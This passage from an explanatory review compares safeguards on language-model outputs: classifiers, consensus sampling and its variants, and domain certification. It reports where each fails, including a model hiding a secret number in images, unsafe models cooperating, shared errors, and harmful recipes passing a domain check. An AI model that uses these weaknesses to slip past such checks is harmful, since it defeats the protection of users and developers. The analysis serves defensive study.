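These figures don't cover careless answers about medicine or cleaning, because the screen checks for help with weapons. It may also be better at catching long instructions than single mistakes. In training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one stray token wouldn't cause a refusal. They expected harmful content to produce a consistent signal, but a wrong dose may differ from the right one by a single token.

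False alarms do less harm if the developer gives users something better than a refusal. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent them to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so users still got an answer. Anthropic had deliberately blocked a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely harmless. People asking about symptoms or lab results often got the weaker model until Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut these biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

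A screen also protects only the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a setting meant for internal use disabled the blocking classifiers on Anthropic's human feedback platforms for eleven months. Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse, but small gaps matter when a screen is otherwise effective. In the example above, if 1% of answers skipped the classifier, the rate of harmful answers delivered would double to about two in a million.

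### Consensus sampling

Classifiers need some definition of harm, and some harms are hard to recognise even with one, such as a secret message that a model hides in an ordinary-looking image. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) propose comparing the probabilities that several models give to the same output instead of inspecting the output.

The method uses k models. The developer assumes that s of them are safe but doesn't need to know which ones, and sets a maximum number of rounds, R.

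1. Choose one of the k models at random and draw an answer x from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to x.
3. Return x with probability (average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).
4. If x is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose three models each give the dose of drug X in a fixed format, and the developer sets s to 2. The correct answer is "5 mg". One model has a peculiar error and gives "50 mg" a probability of 0.02, while the other two give it 0.0001. If a model draws "50 mg", the chance of accepting it is

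0.0001 / [(0.02 + 0.0001 + 0.0001) / 3] = 0.0001 / 0.00673 ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5%. The method almost always accepts "5 mg", because all three models consider it very likely. With two rounds, it returns "50 mg" about once in 10,000 times and abstains about as often. The faulty model alone would give the overdose once in 50 times, and a random choice among the three models would give it once in 149.

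The guarantee follows from multiplying two numbers. In any one round, the probability of drawing x is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s smallest, so no group of s models gives x a lower average probability than that. Adding up the harmful answers and the rounds gives

P(harmful answer) ≤ R × (average probability of harm among the s safest models).

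This holds for every prompt and every definition of harm, even one that nobody has written down. It also holds if the other k − s models are malicious. If the safest two models have a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer and R is 10, the combined system's chance is at most 10 in a million.

The limit applies to one prompt at a time, so the risk still accumulates over many prompts. An application that automatically retries after each abstention in effect uses a larger R.

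Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a made-up credit card number in its images. With s = 2, the method never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts when R was 1 and on none when R was 4.

This was an easy case because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly, and the third gave its own images a probability of 1. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%.

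### Why long answers lead to abstention

Two safe models can give the same advice in different words, and consensus sampling treats different wordings as different answers. Let Z be the sum, over all possible answers, of the average of the s smallest probabilities. Each round succeeds with probability Z, so the chance of abstaining is

(1 − Z)^R.

In the dose example, Z is about 0.99. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for three models of which two are safe, Z is at least half the overlap between the safe models. The overlap is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of the two probabilities that the safe models give each answer. If the overlap is 0.2, the probability of abstaining is therefore at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for 10 rounds and about 1% for 44. However, 44 rounds also raise the limit on risk to 44 times the risk of the safest models.

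Overlap can shrink quickly as answers get longer. For example, two safe models might repeatedly choose between two harmless wordings, one model with probabilities of 60% and 40% and the other with 40% and 60%. Their overlap is 80% for one choice, but only about 4% for 100 independent choices. The upper limit on the chance of abstaining after 10 rounds rises from 0.6% to about 80%.

In practice, choices of wording aren't independent, since a model that starts with one style of punctuation tends to keep using it. Even so, Kalai and colleagues call low overlap between ordinary language models a crucial limitation. They expect the method to work more naturally for yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers, and they suggest training models to stay close to a common distribution.

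### Errors that models share

Consensus sampling suppresses a mistake that only a minority of the models make. If all three models in the dose example gave "50 mg" a probability of 0.02, perhaps because they had learned it from the same web pages, the acceptance probability would be 100%. If two of them shared the error, the average of the two smallest probabilities would be about 0.01, so the method would still produce the error about half as often as either faulty model.

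The method can even make a shared error more common. Suppose all the models repeat a popular myth in the same words with probability 0.02, but word their correct explanations differently, so that Z is only 0.5. The average of the smallest probabilities for the myth is still 0.02. Since only half of the rounds produce an accepted answer, the myth makes up 4% of the answers delivered. The guarantee permits this because it allows up to R times the safest models' risk.

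To measure how often models make the same mistakes, Liu had four models from different developers answer the same questions. He uses the term "shared-error floor" for the fraction of questions on which all four give the same wrong answer, because no measure of agreement could reveal those mistakes.

| Test | Same wrong answer from all models |
|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics, 60 problems) | 0% |
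| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 4.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 14.3% |

The MMLU-Pro figure may overstate shared misconceptions, because wrong answers can coincide more easily on a multiple-choice test than on open questions. But the zero for AIME comes from only 60 problems. These figures also come from a majority vote with one answer per model, so they measure a limitation that consensus sampling shares, though they don't test consensus sampling itself.

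Agreement can be especially uninformative in medicine. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied panels of models that reach a consensus over several rounds. It reports that the level of final agreement on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, hardly distinguished correct consensus from wrong consensus. Agreement was higher for a correct consensus than for a wrong one in about 51% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. A score based on how the consensus had formed raised this to about 70%.

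The researchers also presented the panels with evidence against their answers. The panels changed a wrong consensus in 14.0–26.5% of cases and a correct one in 3.3–5.5%. A system could use such changes to decide when to abstain, but the panels kept most of their wrong answers.

### An attempt to avoid abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often and performs badly when unsafe models cooperate. Its alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, starts with the same R rounds but keeps the rejected answers so that it never has to abstain. If every round fails, it takes the rejected answers with the highest acceptance probabilities and returns the one with the largest sum of its n − s highest model probabilities, where n is the number of models.

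The researchers based the safe models' probabilities on the outputs of small Qwen models and altered those probabilities to simulate unsafe models. The table shows average results, with the last row calculated from the other two.

| Outcome | Consensus sampling, safe majority | Reliable version, safe majority | Consensus sampling, unsafe models cooperate | Reliable version, unsafe models cooperate |
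|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 71.8% | 0% | 83.0% | 0% |
| Answer from a safe model | 20.4% | 82.9% | 1.5% | 67.9% |
| Answer from an unsafe model | 7.8% | 17.1% | 15.6% | 32.1% |

The paper reports a large improvement in the middle row, which it calls the "safe rate", but an abstention lowers that rate even though it harms nobody. The reliable version delivered an answer from an unsafe model about twice as often in both settings. Its advantage is that it answers every request, and a larger share of its answers come from safe models. These rates also measure where answers come from, not whether they cause harm, since an unsafe model can write a harmless answer and a safe one can make a mistake.

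The new method also has a weaker guarantee. Its limit on risk has an extra term,

(1 − Z)^R × (probability that the fallback answer is harmful).

The paper treats this term as negligible for large R, which is reasonable when the models overlap substantially. But if Z is one in a million and R is 10, the method uses the fallback for more than 99.99% of requests, and the guarantee is then almost meaningless. The original method would nearly always abstain here, which is safe but provides no useful output.

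In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) avoid abstention by applying consensus during training. They fine-tune a separate "teacher" model on each source of data. In the simplest version, they take the lowest probability any teacher gives each possible next token, rescale these values to sum to 1, and sample from them to generate new training text. They then train a fresh model on that text, so users need only one model.

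This method also assumes that the sources don't share an unwanted effect. In one experiment, it reduced unsafe medical advice while keeping the model's ability to classify users' requests. The medical test had only 80 answers per method, so even if none had been unsafe, the true rate of unsafe advice could have been nearly 4%.

### Keeping a model to one subject

Many companies need a chatbot for only one subject. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) uses this restriction to limit the probability of any particular off-subject answer, whatever the prompt. Its method, VALID, compares the main model with a small "guide" model trained only on text about the permitted subject.

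The main model draws an answer x to prompt c. Let N be the number of tokens in x, p(x | c) the main model's probability for it and g(x) the guide's. The system returns x if

p(x | c) ≤ 2^(dN) × g(x),

where d sets how far the main model may exceed the guide per token. Otherwise it draws again, and it abstains after T failures. One draw can therefore return x with a probability of at most 2^(dN) × g(x), and T draws give

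P(the system returns x) ≤ T × 2^(dN) × g(x).

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side because the guide never sees it. No wording of the prompt can raise the limit.

If T = 1 and d = 3, for example, the main model can exceed the guide's probability by a factor of 8 per token on average. If the guide gives the tokens of an off-subject answer an average probability of 1 in 1,000, the limit for a 20-token answer is (8/1,000)^20, or about 10⁻⁴². For a two-token answer, it is about 1 in 16,000. If the guide's average for an on-subject answer is 0.2, the formula gives a number above 1, so it imposes no limit.

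Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. When they set d so that the system rejected 10% of on-subject texts, 95% of the off-subject texts in each test had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰.

Stricter limits make the system reject more good answers. On PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, the unrestricted model scored 73.4%. With limits in place, a question counted only if the model answered correctly and the system also accepted the reference answer. The score fell to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ on the probability of every off-subject text in the test set, and to 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

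Each of these limits applies to one exact text. The total probability of going off-subject is a sum over a huge number of texts, and Emde and colleagues say that finding a limit on that sum is intractable. In the example with d = 3, the formula could limit the total for 20-token answers only if the guide produced off-subject text less than about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

The distinction affects their practical example, a service that handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one off-subject answer a year from a chosen set. They recommend a limit of about 10⁻⁹. The service would handle about 315 million requests a year, so any one text would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average. But if the set contained 1,000 texts, the guarantee would allow about 300 appearances a year.

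The guide also scores an answer without its question. Emde and colleagues describe a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year", which is sensible if the question is how often to file a tax report but bad advice if it is how often to shower. They suggest training the main model to repeat the subject in its answer so that the guide can identify it. This wouldn't help with wrong answers on the right subject, and they acknowledge that a small guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings.

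They mention a meal-planning tool that produced toxic recipes as a reason for restricting models, but such a recipe could pass this test. With d = 3, a 100-token recipe can pass with up to 2^300 times the probability that the guide assigns it. If the main model assigned one poisonous ingredient a million times the guide's probability, that would add a factor of only about 2^20. The method is much better suited to keeping a tax chatbot from discussing medicine than to keeping a medical chatbot from giving the wrong dose.

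### Choosing a method

| Method | What developers need in advance | Guarantee | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Examples of harm or written rules about it | None, only measured rates | Harmless answers that resemble harmful ones |
| Consensus sampling | Several models whose probabilities they can calculate, with at least s of them safe | For each prompt, a risk at most R times the average of the safest s models | Many long or unusual answers, and the computing time for several models |
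| Domain certification | Text about the permitted subject, and a guide trained only on it | A limit on each exact text, for every prompt | Other subjects and some good on-subject answers |

Of the three methods, only a classifier can easily cover a general assistant's long answers. The other two also need access to the main model's probabilities.

A developer could combine screening and consensus sampling in one product. A pharmacy chatbot might use one model to write its explanation, with a classifier screening the output, and use consensus sampling only for the dose, where safe models' answers should overlap. If the models disagreed, the chatbot could leave out the dose and refer the user to a pharmacist. An error shared by all the models would still get through unless the chatbot also checked the dose against a reliable reference.
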